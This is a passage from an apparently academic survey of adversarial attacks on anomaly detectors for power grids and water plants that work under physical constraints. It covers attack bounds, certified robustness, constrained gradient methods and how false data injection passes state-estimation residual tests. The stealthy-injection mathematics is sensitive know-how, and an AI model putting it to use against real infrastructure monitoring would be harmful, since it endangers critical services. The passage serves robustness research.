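The ordering is only partial. An attacker cannot derive the architecture from labels or vice versa, so neither dominates the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also rank information about the training data, the training procedure and the defenses separately. In their scheme, an attacker who has the parameters but no training data is therefore not comparable with one who has the training data but can only query for labels.

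An optimal supreme attacker gains nothing from the training data, because it knows the model, the input and the correct label, and the loss L(f(x + δ), y) depends only on these. Fenaux and Kerschbaum see a similar pattern in published attacks, where information about data and training made little difference to attackers who had the parameters but was crucial to those who had to train a surrogate model.

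The ordering ranks attackers by what they know. An attack that uses the parameters can still do worse than one that uses only labels, if its algorithm makes poor use of the parameters.

### What has to match

For the bound to hold in an experiment, both attackers must face the same model and start from the same inputs. If a researcher trains a detector twice and runs the supreme attack on one copy and the constrained attack on the other, the constrained attack may do better only because its copy is weaker. The constrained attacker may still compute the attack on a surrogate, as in *ConAML*'s black-box tests, as long as the researcher scores the result on the operator's model.

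The supreme attacker must also maximize the same quantity that the evaluation measures. Suppose a classifier has three classes and the attacker maximizes cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. At one reachable input, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each, so it answers correctly with a loss of 1.08. At another, it gives the correct class 0.48 and one wrong class 0.52, so it answers incorrectly with a loss of only 0.73. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first input and fails to fool the model, while a constrained attacker who can reach only the second succeeds. The bound on the loss still holds, but it does not carry over to accuracy. With two classes this cannot happen, because every wrong answer has a higher loss than every right one.

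*ConAML* also scores attacks by the amount of false data they inject and the time they take. The bound does not apply to these measures, because the supreme attacker does not optimize for either.

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes raises a similar problem. Pierazzi and colleagues note that if the attacker in feature space pushes the score as far as possible, the real attack can at best equal it. If that attacker stops just past the boundary, the side effects of building a real program can make the real attack's score either better or worse than the feature-space attack's. A researcher can then compare whether each attacker can succeed, but not how confidently the model errs.

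The feasible sets must also be nested, meaning that the supreme attacker can produce every input the constrained attacker can. Equal budgets usually ensure this, because physical laws can only shrink the set of inputs that the budget allows.

The bound does not hold when the two attackers face different kinds of limit and each can produce images the other can't. A standard digital attack might be allowed to change every pixel of an image, but by at most 8/256 of the full range. A sticker on a road sign changes only a small area of the picture, but it can turn a black pixel white, which is 32 times the digital attacker's limit. The digital attacker therefore can't produce the picture with the sticker, but can change pixels that the sticker does not cover. So the usual digital attack does not bound the sticker attack, even though the sticker's maker has to cope with printing, lighting and viewing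 angle.

Raising the per-pixel budget until it includes the sticker makes the bound trivial, because the budget would have to cover the full range of pixel values and the attacker could then replace the whole picture. A useful baseline keeps the sticker's size and position but lets the supreme attacker set the pixels inside it freely. This drops only the constraints whose effect we want to measure.

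Fenaux and Kerschbaum had the same difficulty when they compared published attacks on ImageNet classifiers. One attack could change pixels by 10/256, another by 8/256, and a third could completely change 1,024 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. They call the comparison disparate and suspect that the different budgets and norms partly explain the different results.

The supreme attacker in *ConAML* can produce everything the constrained attackers can, whether or not it can rewrite uncompromised sensors, so the paper's sets are nested in both cases.

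When nobody has written the constraints down, researchers can try to learn them from data. The proof implies that the learned rules should err on the loose side, because rules that are too strict exclude inputs a real attacker could produce, and an attack computed under them no longer bounds the real one. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* therefore defines the worst-case adversary as the one facing the least restrictive rules its method can learn, meaning those that reject the fewest inputs.

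### The best attack is usually out of reach

The last condition is that the supreme attacker finds the best input in S, and for neural networks this condition usually fails. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) calls an attack exact if it always finds the smallest change that works, and heuristic otherwise. The gradient methods researchers use on neural networks are heuristic.

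Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which use only addition, multiplication by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They construct networks that compute logical formulas, so finding an adversarial example means finding true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. A tester can confirm that an attack works by running the model once on the altered input, but a proof that no attack works has to account for every input within the budget. These are worst-case results, and the networks that people train may be easier.

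Some simpler models allow an exact answer. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) presents an efficient algorithm for finding the smallest change to the input that alters its label.

Researchers have compared heuristic attacks on neural networks with exact answers only where the network was small enough to compute both. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), the true smallest change was in many cases 30% or 40% smaller than the best one that an iterative attack found, even on a very small network. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly toward the true answer, gradient descent found it, so the attack had failed because it initially moved in the wrong direction.

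Marro and Lombardi's results are more encouraging. A pool of seven heuristic attacks overestimated the true minimum distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65% on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because the earlier figure is for individual bad cases, while this one is an average over many inputs, with seven attacks to choose from. Neither result shows how close heuristic attacks come to the true minimum on large networks, where nobody can compute it.

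Even closely related attacks can succeed on different sets of inputs. On one CIFAR-10 model in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), PGD found adversarial examples for 3,148 inputs. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, found them for all of these and 194 more.

Running more attacks narrows the error without removing it. None of the 576 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues compared was best at every budget.

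### The ordering of accuracies

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, so a stronger attack leaves a lower accuracy. If all the conditions hold, then

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the optimal supreme attack ≤ accuracy under the optimal feasible attack ≤ accuracy under any computed feasible attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the model's correct answer. The first inequality holds because the optimal supreme attack cannot break a certified input and may also fail on uncertified ones. The second is the bound from the start of this section. The third holds because a computed attack can miss adversarial examples but cannot find ones that do not exist.

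If all of a computed attack's outputs are feasible, it can't lower accuracy more than the optimal feasible attack does. Li and colleagues compared their attacks with an earlier method by Erba and colleagues, which uses a neural network to make altered readings look physically normal, and found that its readings could still break the physical constraints. Such an attack is partly unconstrained, so it may lower accuracy further than the optimal feasible attack would.

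The computed supreme attack, which is what *ConAML* and most other studies report, is missing from the chain. It cannot leave a lower accuracy than the optimal supreme attack, but otherwise it can fall anywhere. Invented figures for a single model make this concrete:

| Quantity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 40% |
| Optimal supreme attack | 55% |
| Optimal feasible attack | 70% |
| Computed feasible attack | 78% |
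| Computed supreme attack, good algorithm | 60% |
| Computed supreme attack, poor algorithm | 85% |

The true constraint gap is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. With the good algorithm, the researcher measures a gap of 78 − 60 = 18 points. With the poor one, the measured gap is 78 − 85 = −7 points, as if physical laws had helped the attacker. In general,

measured gap = true gap + shortfall of the feasible attack − shortfall of the supreme attack,

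where an attack's shortfall is how far the accuracy it leaves exceeds the accuracy that the optimal attack would leave. In the example with the poor algorithm, this is 15 + 8 − 30 = −7. The two shortfalls can cancel, so a plausible gap does not show that either attack was good.

If all the other conditions hold, a negative gap proves that the supreme attack was not optimal, because the supreme attacker could have submitted the constrained attacker's inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the same reasoning to test attacks on image classifiers. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, a larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed. Violations of these expectations do occur in practice, and they indicate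 that the attack is failing, not that the model is robust.

A tester can correct a negative gap by also counting the constrained attack's successes as successes of the supreme attack. The two computed results are then in the right order, but the optimal supreme accuracy is still unknown, because both attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples.

### What a certificate adds

A computed attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not show that the model is safe. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no change within a stated budget alters the model's output, even through an attack nobody has thought of.

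We already have such a proof for the two-reading detector. A Euclidean change of length d moves the score by at most 5d, where 5 is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. With a budget of 0.3, the score therefore cannot fall below 0.5, and the alarm keeps sounding. The proof covers every constrained attacker with the same budget, and we did not have to run an attack.

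The certificate can be very conservative for a constrained attacker. It covers budgets below 0.4, the smallest budget at which the supreme attacker succeeds. But if a physical law forces an attacker's changes to sum to zero, that attacker needs a budget of at least 2.83. A proof that used this constraint could certify a budget about seven times as large.

A verifier can start with a range for each input to a neural network and compute the range of each unit's possible values, layer by layer, through to the output. If the lowest possible difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score is positive, no input within those ranges can change the answer.

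The ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network computes the score 2 + u − v, where the hidden units u and v both copy the same reading, currently 5, so the score is always 2. If the attacker can change the reading by up to 1.5, u and v each range from 3.5 to 6.5. A method that treats the two ranges separately calculates a lowest score of 2 + 3.5 − 6.5 = −1, so it cannot certify the input, even though no attack can succeed. This is one reason certified accuracy can be well below accuracy under an optimal attack.

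CROWN-IBP reduces the problem by combining such ranges with tighter linear bounds. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used it to train a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested each image at 14 budgets from 0 to 16/255. It certified an image at a budget only if the lower bound on the difference between the correct class and every other class was positive.

The same study uses a second method, randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and takes a vote among the model's answers. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe against small changes. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under the noise, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

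R = σ · z(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The researchers used 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 to find a lower limit for p, and the classifier gave no answer when that limit was below one half. They measured certified accuracy at a distance of 0.25, which requires a p of about 84%.

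This second kind of certificate gives a statistical guarantee, because p is estimated from random samples. The error probability in this study is 0.001. The guarantee applies to the classifier that takes the vote, not to the underlying network, so results from attacking the network alone do not belong in the ordering of accuracies above.

A certificate applies only to the budget for which it was proved. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), a CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 85.4% on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy was 44.3% at a Euclidean distance of 0.75 and 12.5% at a distance of 2. Certificates are therefore of limited use in a power grid, where attackers prefer large errors, because a certificate for small changes to the readings gives no assurance against large ones.

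A proof can also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds numbers, so the certificate may fail when the model runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* addresses this problem.

Researchers often report a certificate and an attack together. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives each model's certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, which can never be lower than the certified accuracy. The optimal supreme accuracy for that budget lies between the two figures, so we know it almost exactly when they are close. A wide gap means that either the proof or the attack is weak. Verification tools, which try to settle such cases, compete every year. Eight teams took part in the 2025 round, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks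 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

Certificates can also bound the constraint gap. In the invented example, accuracy under the best feasible attack is at most 78%, the figure for the computed feasible attack, and accuracy under the best supreme attack is at least 40%, the certified figure. The true gap is therefore at most 38 points. A lower limit is harder to get because it requires a certificate for the constrained attacker's feasible set. If a proof that used the physical laws certified 62% of inputs, and the good supreme attack left 60%, the gap would be at least 2 points. Without such a proof, it remains possible that the physical laws make no difference and that the constrained attack was simply a poor one.

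## How physical constraints are built into an attack

A constrained attacker has to increase the loss while keeping the readings physically possible. Some algorithms do this badly and find much weaker attacks than the physical laws allow. A researcher who relies on one of these algorithms will overestimate how much protection the laws give.

### Changes that keep the equations true

When the physical laws are linear equalities, the attacker can check a change without looking at the readings. Let x_C be the readings of the compromised sensors. Before the attack they satisfy Φx_C = c, and afterwards they must satisfy Φ(x_C + δ_C) = c. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

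Φδ_C = 0.

The constants cancel. At the junction, Φ is (1, −1, −1), so the change to Meter 1 must equal the sum of the changes to Meters 2 and 3, regardless of the meter readings.

Li and colleagues point out that if two changes satisfy this equation, so do their sum and any multiple of either. An attack can therefore build up its change over many steps, and the total is valid if every step is. Shrinking a whole step also keeps it valid, but clipping single readings can break the equation. For example, the change (1.5, 0.5, 1) satisfies it, but limiting each meter's change to one ampere gives (1, 0.5, 1), which does not.

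The proof that a valid nonzero change always exists assumes that meters are installed only to measure quantities that vary. If the equations determined every compromised reading, those readings would be constant, which contradicts the assumption. But this argument only covers equations that involve compromised sensors alone. An attacker who controls only Meter 1 cannot change its reading without breaking Kirchhoff's law, even though the reading varies all day, because the law ties it to two meters outside the attacker's control.

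### Why false data injection passes the bad-data test

Grid operators do not check their readings one junction at a time. They estimate the state of the whole grid, a list of quantities such as the voltage angle at each bus (a node where lines meet), and then ask whether the readings fit that state. In the linear approximation that engineers call the DC model, the readings z and the state s are related by

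z = Hs + noise.

The matrix H has one row per meter and one column per state variable, and its entries depend on how the lines are connected and on their impedance. The operator estimates the state by weighted least squares, where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters:

ŝ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

The residual, z − Hŝ, is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimated state. If its length exceeds a threshold, the operator treats the readings as bad.

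Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows H can pass this test by adding a = Hc to the readings. Here c is any list of errors that the attacker wants to put into the estimated state. Adding Hc to z shifts the estimate by

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = c,

so the new residual is

z + Hc − H(ŝ + c) = z − Hŝ,

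which is the old residual. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too.

At the junction, the state is the pair of outgoing currents, and the rows of H are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose noise makes the meters read 10.1, 6 and 4. With equal weights, the residual's length is 0.058. An attacker who wants the second outgoing current to look one ampere larger sets c = (0, 1), which gives a = (1, 0, 1) and readings of 11.1, 6 and 5. The residual's length is still 0.058. Raising Meter 1 alone by one ampere would have increased it to 0.635.

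This is another form of the condition Φδ = 0. The matrix P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ projects any list of numbers onto the combinations of the columns of H. A change a has the form Hc exactly when Pa = a, or (P − I)a = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Li and colleagues therefore use P − I as the constraint matrix for their power grid. At the junction, every row of P − I is a multiple of (1, −1, −1).

The same condition applies to the change v that *ConAML*'s attacker adds to the false data a to mislead the classifier. If (P − I)v = 0, then a + v also passes the bad-data test. But v also changes the error in the estimated state, and v = −a would remove that error. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) reports that other researchers have used Carlini and Wagner's attack to choose v because it keeps v small and so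 preserves the purpose of the original false data.

Whether a valid change exists depends on which meters the attacker controls. With m meters and n state variables, the readings must satisfy m − n independent equations. An attacker who controls k meters can change k readings, so a valid nonzero change always exists when k is greater than m − n. At the junction, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. Li and colleagues' simulated grid has 46 meters and 39 buses, which gives 38 voltage angles relative to a reference bus, so m − n is 8. An attacker who controls ten of its meters therefore has at least two linearly independent valid changes.

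This condition guarantees a valid change for any choice of meters, but a well-chosen set can be far smaller. On a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, the guarantee requires more than 800. Liu and colleagues found that ten meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

### Turning a gradient into a valid step

The gradient of the classifier's loss usually points in a direction that breaks the equations. One remedy is orthogonal projection, which replaces the gradient with the nearest valid direction. Let G be the gradient restricted to the compromised sensors. If the rows of Φ are independent, its projection is

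p = G − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ΦG.

At the junction, G = (2, −1, 1), and its first entry exceeds the sum of the other two by 2. The projection spreads this excess over the three meters, giving p = (1.33, −0.33, 1.67). A small step along p changes the loss in proportion to G·p. This equals ‖p‖², which is never negative, so the step does not lower the loss.

*ConAML* uses a different rule. It divides the compromised sensors into free ones, F, and dependent ones, D, whose changes follow from the free ones through a matrix A:

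δ_D = Aδ_F.

The algorithm keeps the gradient entries of the free sensors, computes the changes to the dependent sensors from them, and discards the dependent sensors' own gradient entries. The resulting step always satisfies the equations, but it may not raise the loss. The expected rise is proportional to

G_F·G_F + G_D·AG_F,

and the second term can be negative and larger than the first.

If we scale each step at the junction so that the largest change is one ampere, projection raises the loss by 2.8, close to the maximum possible rise of 3. Substitution raises it by 2 if Meter 1 or Meter 2 is the dependent meter, and by 2.67 if Meter 3 is. The attacker's success with substitution therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of which meter to treat as dependent.

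The choice matters much more in the earlier example from *ConAML*, where the loss 2x² + 2y² has gradient (1.6, 4.8) at (0.4, 1.2) and the readings must stay on the line 2x + y = 2. *ConAML* does not apply its substitution rule to this example, but the calculation is short.

Projection gives (−1.6, 3.2), the uphill direction along the line. If x is free, substitution keeps x's gradient entry, 1.6, and y must change by −2 × 1.6 = −3.2 to satisfy the constraint. The resulting step, (1.6, −3.2), is opposite to the projected gradient, so it lowers the loss. If y is free, the step is (−2.4, 4.8), which raises the loss.

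The rule fails when x is free because it ignores what happens to y. Raising x increases the loss slightly, but the forced fall in y reduces it by much more. The next step does not correct the error, because the gradient entry for x stays positive and the search keeps raising x. Suppose that each attacker may move a Euclidean distance of at most 0.894:

| Attack | Final readings | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
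| No physical constraint | (0.68, 2.05) | 9.3 |
| Constrained, by projection | (0, 2) | 8.0 |
| Constrained, by substitution with y free | (0, 2) | 8.0 |
| Constrained, by substitution with x free | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 |

The loss started at 3.2, so the attacker in the last row would have done better to leave the readings alone. The true constraint gap is 9.3 − 8.0 = 1.3. A researcher who made x the free variable would measure a gap of 7.7, nearly six times as large, and would wrongly conclude that the physical law protected the model well, when the extra 6.4 comes from a weak constrained search.

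To fix this, the attacker applies the chain rule and changes the free sensors by G_F + AᵀG_D. In the example, the change to x is 1.6 − 2 × 4.8 = −8, so the attacker correctly lowers x and raises y.

Despite this error, *ConAML*'s white-box attacks fooled its detectors almost every time. The first term in the expected rise always helps, while the second can help or hurt, so the error doesn't imply that the attacks usually went the wrong way. But it can make the attacker take extra steps or make a larger change, and it could matter more when the attack has a small budget or little time.

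A change of units can also spoil a projection. Detectors usually work with readings normalized by subtracting each meter's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 amperes for Meter 1 and 1 ampere for the others. The normalized change (1, 0, 1) appears to obey Kirchhoff's law, but in amperes it is (2, 0, 1), which doesn't. Razzaque and Hira (2026) met this problem in *GenAI-FDIA* when they trained generative models to produce false data for simulated grids. On a 30-bus grid, projecting in normalized units cut the share of attacks that passed the bad-data test from about 55% to under 2%. When they converted the attacks back to physical units before projecting them onto the columns of H, all of them passed.

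### Projection does not need a convex loss

Projection only requires the feasible set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two valid points contains only valid points. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point inside it, and finding that point doesn't involve the classifier. Li and colleagues avoid PGD because neural networks are not convex, but that concerns the loss rather than the projection.

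The changes δ that satisfy Φδ = 0 form a convex set, as do those that satisfy a linear inequality or stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. The intersection of such sets is also convex. *ConAML* uses only these kinds of constraints, so projection would have worked.

*Frame the adversary* (2026) shows how little the classifier matters to this step. Its perturbation budget is an ellipsoid, which allows larger changes in some directions than in others:

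δᵀMδ ≤ ε².

For any change δ, the paper derives the nearest permitted change as (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ. If δ is outside the permitted set, λ is chosen to put the result on the set's boundary. The proof that this nearest point is unique does not use the model, but it requires M to be positive definite, which makes the set a true ellipsoid.

A non-convex constraint set can make an attack harder. For example, if a relay can report only 0 or 1, the value 0.5 is equally close to both, and rounding it to either may erase the gain from the gradient step.

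*Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) later adopted the iterative projection framework that *ConAML* had rejected. It described a step that projects the gradient onto the solutions of the grid's equations, but carried out that step with *ConAML*'s substitution rule. Chen and colleagues summarize this attack as PGD. Anyone comparing constraint gaps therefore needs to check the algorithm, because the name alone doesn't establish which direction the attack takes.

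### Inequalities

Physical limits such as "the flow through this pipe cannot exceed the flow through that one" leave the attacker free to move until the readings reach the limit. *ConAML* handles them by trial and error:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step, changing only the compromised sensors.
2. Check every inequality. If all of them hold, accept the step and start again.
3. If some fail, return to the last valid point and treat the violated limits as equalities. Take a new step that leaves their left-hand sides unchanged.
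4. Check again. If the new step violates further limits, add them to the list and repeat. Once a step is valid, clear the list.

With the same loss, 2x² + 2y², and the limit 2x + y ≤ 2, an attacker starts at (0.3, 1), where the loss is 2.18. A gradient step whose largest change is 0.3 leads to (0.39, 1.3), which is invalid because 2x + y is 2.08. The attacker returns to (0.3, 1) and, with y as the free variable, moves parallel to the limit to (0.15, 1.3). This raises the loss to 3.43 and keeps 2x + y at 1.6. An ordinary gradient step from there to (0.18, 1.6) is valid.

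PGD would have moved the invalid point to the nearest point on the limit, (0.358, 1.284), where the loss is 3.55. In this example, PGD does slightly better than *ConAML*'s method and needs no second attempt. *ConAML*'s method also has the same weakness as its substitution rule. If x were the free variable, the step parallel to the limit would reduce the loss.

Inequalities also allow for measurement noise. In the water treatment plant that *ConAML* studies, two flow meters should agree, but the attacker only has to keep their difference within 0.0403. That gives two inequalities, one for each sign of the difference. Li and colleagues set this tolerance at twice the largest difference in the data. A looser tolerance permits more attacks, so the constraint gap depends partly on the tolerance researchers choose.

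### Missing readings and limited time

Suppose an attacker controls Meters 1 and 3 but cannot see Meter 2. The attacker can still satisfy Kirchhoff's law by changing Meters 1 and 3 by the same amount, whatever Meter 2 reads. Fooling the classifier is harder, because its gradient depends on all three readings.

*ConAML* looks for one change that works for many possible values of the readings the attacker cannot see. The attacker takes sets of plausible readings for the unseen sensors from historical data and combines each set with the real readings of the compromised sensors. The algorithm goes through the resulting inputs in turn, adding whatever is needed to the change to fool the model on each one. After each addition, it tests the change on all of the inputs, and it stops when the model classifies less than a chosen share of them correctly.

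The method adapts an idea from image research, where a single "universal" perturbation can make a classifier mislabel many pictures. *ConAML*'s version computes a new change for each set of compromised readings, so it can use whatever the attacker knows. Any sum of valid changes is also valid, so the total change still satisfies the linear equalities.

A search that works through the samples one at a time can oscillate if raising a reading fools the model on one sample and lowering it fools the model on another. Nishad and colleagues report that *ConAML* does this and often settles on a poor result.

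To meet the time limit, Li and colleagues cap the number of search steps and of passes through the samples, and end each search as soon as the model makes a mistake. Their slowest attack on the power grid took about 0.4 seconds, well within the 2 to 4 seconds that a traditional control system allows. But newer sensors called phasor measurement units report 10 to 60 times a second, which leaves the attacker between 17 and 100 milliseconds. An attacker who has to stop early may miss a change that the physical laws allow, so a comparison with the supreme attacker measures how much the time limit and the physical laws together weaken the attack.

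### Nonlinear and mixed constraints

Many physical relations are not linear. Electrical power, for example, is voltage times current, so 10 volts and 2 amperes give 20 watts. Raising the voltage by 1 volt adds 2 watts, and raising the current by 1 ampere adds 10, but doing both adds 13 watts rather than 12. Because the sum of two valid changes may not be valid, the attacker cannot rely on the linear condition Φδ = 0.

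False data injection still works if the attacker knows the state of the grid. In the full AC model, the readings are a nonlinear function h of the state. Chen and colleagues give the undetectable attack as

a = h(ŝ + c) − h(ŝ).

With the false state ŝ + c, the residual is z + a − h(ŝ + c) = z − h(ŝ), the same as without the attack. In the linear case the attacker needed only H, but here they also need ŝ, because the required a depends on the current state.

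*ConAML*'s appendix covers constraints in which some readings are explicit functions of the others. The attacker changes the free readings and recalculates the rest, for example by choosing a voltage and a current and multiplying them to get the power. This method does not work when the equations cannot be solved for some of the readings, or when the constraints mix numbers with categories.

Researchers who attack models of tabular data, such as loan applications and network traffic, face both problems. In a loan application, the monthly installment has to follow from the amount, interest rate and term. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) first tried running PGD without constraints and then using a mathematical solver to find a valid point nearby. No attack succeeded, because either the classifier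 still classified the corrected input correctly or the solver found no valid point within the budget.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) corrects the input throughout the attack instead of only at the end. It alternates a few PGD steps with a few steps of a diffusion model, a type of generative model, which move the input back toward satisfying the constraints. The next PGD steps then have a chance to regain the attack strength lost in each correction.

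**Penalties.** Simonetto and colleagues instead made the constraints part of the attack's objective. Their method, constrained projected gradient descent or CPGD, converts each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the constraint holds:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| u is at most w | The excess of u over w, or zero if there is none |
| u equals w | The distance between u and w |
| u is one of several allowed values | The distance from u to the nearest allowed value |
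| Two constraints must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two constraints must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

CPGD then maximizes the loss minus the sum of the penalties. It leaves non-convex penalties out of the gradient and corrects violations of those constraints in a separate repair step.

A penalty makes the attacker obey a physical law only if its weight is large enough. At the junction, suppose the attacker has raised Meters 1 and 3 by one ampere, which obeys Kirchhoff's law and increases the loss by 3. Lowering Meter 2 by v amperes would increase the loss by another v but violate the law by v amperes. CPGD's penalty is then exactly v, which cancels the gain, so the attacker has no reason to prefer the valid readings. The attacker would break the law if the weight were smaller and obey it if the weight were larger. In general, the right weight depends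 on the gradient, which the researcher does not know in advance.

**Weights that adjust themselves.** Nishad and colleagues' method, CAPX, adjusts the weights during the attack by using an augmented Lagrangian. At the junction, we can start with a squared penalty, (ρ/2)v². The attacker maximizes

3 + v − (ρ/2)v²,

which gives v = 1/ρ, or 0.1 amperes when ρ = 10. A larger ρ shrinks the violation but never removes it. An augmented Lagrangian therefore also subtracts λv, and it increases λ by ρv after each round. Here λ rises from 0 to 10 × 0.1 = 1, the objective becomes 3 + v − v − 5v², and its maximum is at v = 0. The attacker now obeys the law exactly, without an enormous penalty that would make the search unstable.

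CAPX applies this technique to a minimum-distance attack. It searches for the smallest change that satisfies every constraint and makes the classifier misclassify many inputs at once, treating each required misclassification as another constraint. Every constraint on every input has its own λ and ρ, and the algorithm raises ρ only where a violation remains, up to a fixed limit. All the inputs share one objective, so they jointly determine each step, whereas *ConAML* processes them one at a time.

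On data from the same water treatment plant, a single CAPX change succeeded on 49.6% of unseen inputs, while *ConAML*'s method succeeded on 10.7%. Both had to satisfy a constraint that Nishad and colleagues had learned from data, not the flow rules in *ConAML*. They found a weighted sum of the readings that stays near zero in normal operation, and required it to be at most one standard deviation above its usual average. This rule sets no lower limit, so it is a loose substitute for the plant's physics. The comparison still shows that two algorithms can differ almost fivefold in success rate under the same constraint.

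In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected four causes for CPGD's failures: it followed a fixed schedule of step sizes, did not adjust to the search's progress, did not check the constraints between steps, and always started from the original input. Their replacement, CAPGD, halves its step size when progress stalls, carries some momentum between steps, and runs from a random starting point as well as the original input. After every step, it also repairs constraints of the form "this feature equals that expression" by recalculating the feature.

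CAPGD found adversarial examples for 6,597 inputs on which CPGD and another gradient attack had both failed, and it succeeded on every input where they had succeeded. But its repair step resembles *ConAML*'s substitution and can fail in the same way. If a researcher writes the constraint in *ConAML*'s example as y = 2 − 2x, an ordinary gradient step raises x, and the repair then lowers y, which lowers the loss. The attacker can't detect this from the penalty, which is zero whenever the constraint holds.

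Simonetto and colleagues' second method, MoEvA2, is an evolutionary search. It needs only the model's probability scores, not gradients, so it also works on random forests. It starts with many copies of the original input, which already satisfies the constraints. In each generation, it combines pairs of candidates and randomly alters the results. It scores every candidate on three goals: a low probability for the correct class, a small change, and a low total penalty. A candidate survives if no other is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The algorithm fills any remaining places from the next-best group.

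Whether constraints appear to protect a model can depend on which of these methods is used. Against the same neural network for loan applications, with the same constraints, CPGD succeeded on 9.85% of inputs and MoEvA2 on 97.48%, so a researcher who ran only CPGD would have concluded that the constraints stopped about 90% of attacks.

Neither kind of search is always better. When Nishad and colleagues attacked a loan model one input at a time, an augmented-Lagrangian attack beat a small MoEvA2 search by 45.2% to 19.4%. When both methods had more steps and MoEvA2 had a larger population, MoEvA2 won by 69.4% to 56.6%. The 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues therefore runs CAPGD first, because it is fast, and then runs MoEvA2 on the inputs where CAPGD fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests newer models with both CAPGD and this combination.

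The combined attack can still stop too soon. On a network-traffic dataset with 360 constraints, every gradient attack failed completely. One neural network kept 94% accuracy after 100 rounds of evolutionary search but dropped to zero after 1,000 rounds.

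## What constraints cost the attacker in power-grid and water-treatment experiments

How much physical laws appear to limit an attacker depends on how we score the attack. Li and colleagues compared their supreme attacker with constrained attackers on a simulated power grid and on data from a water treatment plant. The detector caught almost the same number of false readings from a constrained attacker with full knowledge as from the supreme attacker. But the constrained attacker injected between 12% and 77% less false data.

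### The two detectors

The grid is the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test network with 46 branches. Li and colleagues simulated one power-flow reading per branch, so the detector takes 46 numbers as input. They generated about 25,000 records each for the defender and the attacker, and added false data to half of each set, using the method that leaves the bad-data residual unchanged. The defender's neural network classified 98.3% of records correctly. The attacker's surrogate, trained on the attacker's own records, reached 97.5%.

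They then chose 10, 13 or 15 meters at random for the attacker to compromise and generated 1,000 false records for each case. These test sets contain no honest readings, so what the paper calls accuracy under attack is a detection rate, the share of false records the detector still labels false.

The water data come from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down but working treatment plant. Li and colleagues used the readings of its 25 sensors during steady operation, 120,093 records in all, and split them between defender and attacker. The defender's network reached 97.2% accuracy and the surrogate 96.7%. The attacker controls two, five or seven flow meters, whose readings have to satisfy these rules:

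- Meter 301 cannot read more than Meter 201.
- Meters 401 and 501 must agree to within 0.0403.
- The sum of Meters 502 and 503 must agree with the sum of Meters 501 and 504 to within 0.153.

The attacker with two meters must satisfy only the first rule, the attacker with five must satisfy the other two, and the attacker with seven must satisfy all three. The plant's managers confirmed the rules.

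SWaT includes recordings of real attacks on the plant, but Li and colleagues made their own anomalies by adding random noise to normal readings. They let the training anomalies break the flow rules, because a detector should also catch obvious faults, but every test record obeys those rules. The detector therefore learned partly from cruder anomalies than those in the test sets. The paper does not report how often either detector caught the test records before the attacker altered them, so we cannot say exactly how much each attack lowered the detection rate.

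Both detectors are tiny by current standards. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the grid network has about 10,700 parameters and the water network has about 3,300.

### Four levels of knowledge and three measures

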